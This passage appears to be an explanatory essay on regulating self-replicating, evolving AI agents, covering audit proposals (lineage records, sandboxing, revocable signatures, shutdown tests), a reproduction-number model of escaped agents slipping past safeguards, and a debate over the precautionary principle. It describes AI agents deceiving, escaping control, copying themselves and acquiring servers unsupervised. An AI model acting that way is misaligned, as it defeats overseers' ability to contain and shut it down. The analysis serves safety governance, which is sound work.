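Public opinion doesn't fully match either framing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposed rules. Respondents preferred rules meant to protect people from harm over rules meant to promote innovation, contrary to the usual conclusion of the race story. But Americans and Chinese did not prefer international rules to national ones, and the calls for pacing depend on international cooperation.

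### From evolutionary biology to rules

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry start from the feral framing and, in their abstract, recommend restricting replication, treating variants of AI models as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

Framing AI in evolutionary terms changes which systems a regulator should worry about. Many proposed AI rules apply to the most capable models. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, so a fairly simple program that copies itself well could be dangerous too. A rule limited to highly capable models would miss such a program.

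Rana and Singh turn the proposal into something an auditor could use. They argue that current frameworks cover a system's intended use, capability and security but don't identify when it becomes a population of agents that persist, change and compete. They cite Continual Harness, a recent system that lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. Their assessment of five properties, including copying and inheritance, is meant to catch such changes. They add two requirements for high-impact agents.

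The first is a lineage record. Developers would have to keep track of each agent's prompts, memories and tools, of any models merged into it, and of its adapters, which are small add-ons that change how a model behaves. The second is a set of conditions for release:

- The agent can't acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that its developer can revoke.
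- The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach.
- An independent system logs its riskier actions.
- The agent passes shutdown tests set in advance, including in conditions unlike its training.

Evolutionary thinking may help people come up with some of these rules, but the rules can be justified without it. For example, an agent that rents its own servers could do serious damage even if it never reproduced, and ordinary computer security is reason enough to forbid agents from doing so.

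The idea of keeping lineage records comes more from the biology. If a hidden fault turns up in an adapter that 200 developers have built on, good records allow someone to warn them all, while without records each developer may have to discover the fault separately. Documentation on Hugging Face already gets shorter from parent model to child, so the information is being lost where it would be most useful.

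The term "genetic material" is a less reliable guide to what the rules can achieve. A laboratory can lock a dangerous virus in a freezer, and moving it means physically carrying it, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world can copy them within hours. Revoking a signature stops an agent only on computers that check signatures, and criminals' computers won't check them. The rules would therefore work best on companies that already control their models, and worst on the scattered users whom Müller and colleagues consider a major source of uncontrolled selection. This is an argument for applying the rules before a model is released.

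The conditions could also encourage workarounds. If agents that keep their memories need an expensive audit, a company might wipe an agent's memory every night and store the same information somewhere else. Auditors would have to check what passes from one version of the agent to the next, whatever the company calls it.

Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are prohibitions. For replication, a regulator could also use the average number of new copies each copy makes, as epidemiologists do with infections. Suppose a self-copying agent makes five attempts to copy itself before someone removes it, and safeguards block 85% of attempts. Each copy then makes an average of 0.75 new ones, and a single escape produces about four copies, including the first, before it dies out. If safeguards block only 75%, the average rises to 1.25, and the population can grow without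 limit. Regulators would have to measure this number for the variants that best evade safeguards, rather than the average variant.

### The dispute over precaution

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle to settle how strict such rules should be when nobody knows how likely the danger is. Under the principle, as formulated in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments shouldn't use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could bring about the collapse of society, Müller and colleagues argue that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

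Boudry replies that the principle is biased against new technology, because it counts the harms of adopting something but not the harms of going without it. He thinks excessive caution about nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He also cites the AstraZeneca vaccine, which Denmark and other countries suspended over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots.

Boudry is partly arguing about a different principle from Müller and colleagues. The Rio wording covers only "cost-effective" measures, so it already requires people to consider costs. Boudry's examples count against a stricter version, in which any imaginable catastrophe is enough to block a technology. But Müller and colleagues also go beyond the Rio wording when they say the worst credible outcome should decide policy. Under that rule, the most pessimistic expert has more influence than all the others,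 so it matters a great deal who counts as an expert. Boudry thinks the debate gives too much weight to machine-learning specialists, who may know little about what it means for a creature to have goals.

Disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is matters more when a policy is expensive. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could support a ban on releasing self-copying agents and still reject a halt to all AI development. As a rough rule, a policy that costs C is worth adopting if it reduces the probability of a loss L by more than C / L. For a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, a ban that cost $10 billion a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the annual risk by more than one in 10,000. A halt that cost $5 trillion a year would have to reduce it by more than five percentage points.

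The calculation is less helpful if the loss is human extinction. Many people would consider that loss infinitely bad, which makes almost any policy that slightly reduces the risk seem worthwhile. But a halt might also delay AI that could help stop a deadly pandemic, so the same reasoning could support opposite policies, and people would still have to compare the probabilities.

Boudry accepts that a stricter standard may be right for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he endorses the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He therefore agrees with Müller and colleagues on the most important rule, although he describes today's AI as domesticated and they warn of an ecosystem beyond human control. They still disagree about how near the danger is, which matters more when a measure is expensive.

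Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how much regulators can foresee. They say that all the conceivable routes by which a new disease could pass from animals to people were known before COVID-19, and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts this, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble. If he is right, a general limit on replication will be more useful than a list of forbidden behaviors, because regulators can enforce the limit without knowing what an AI would do next.
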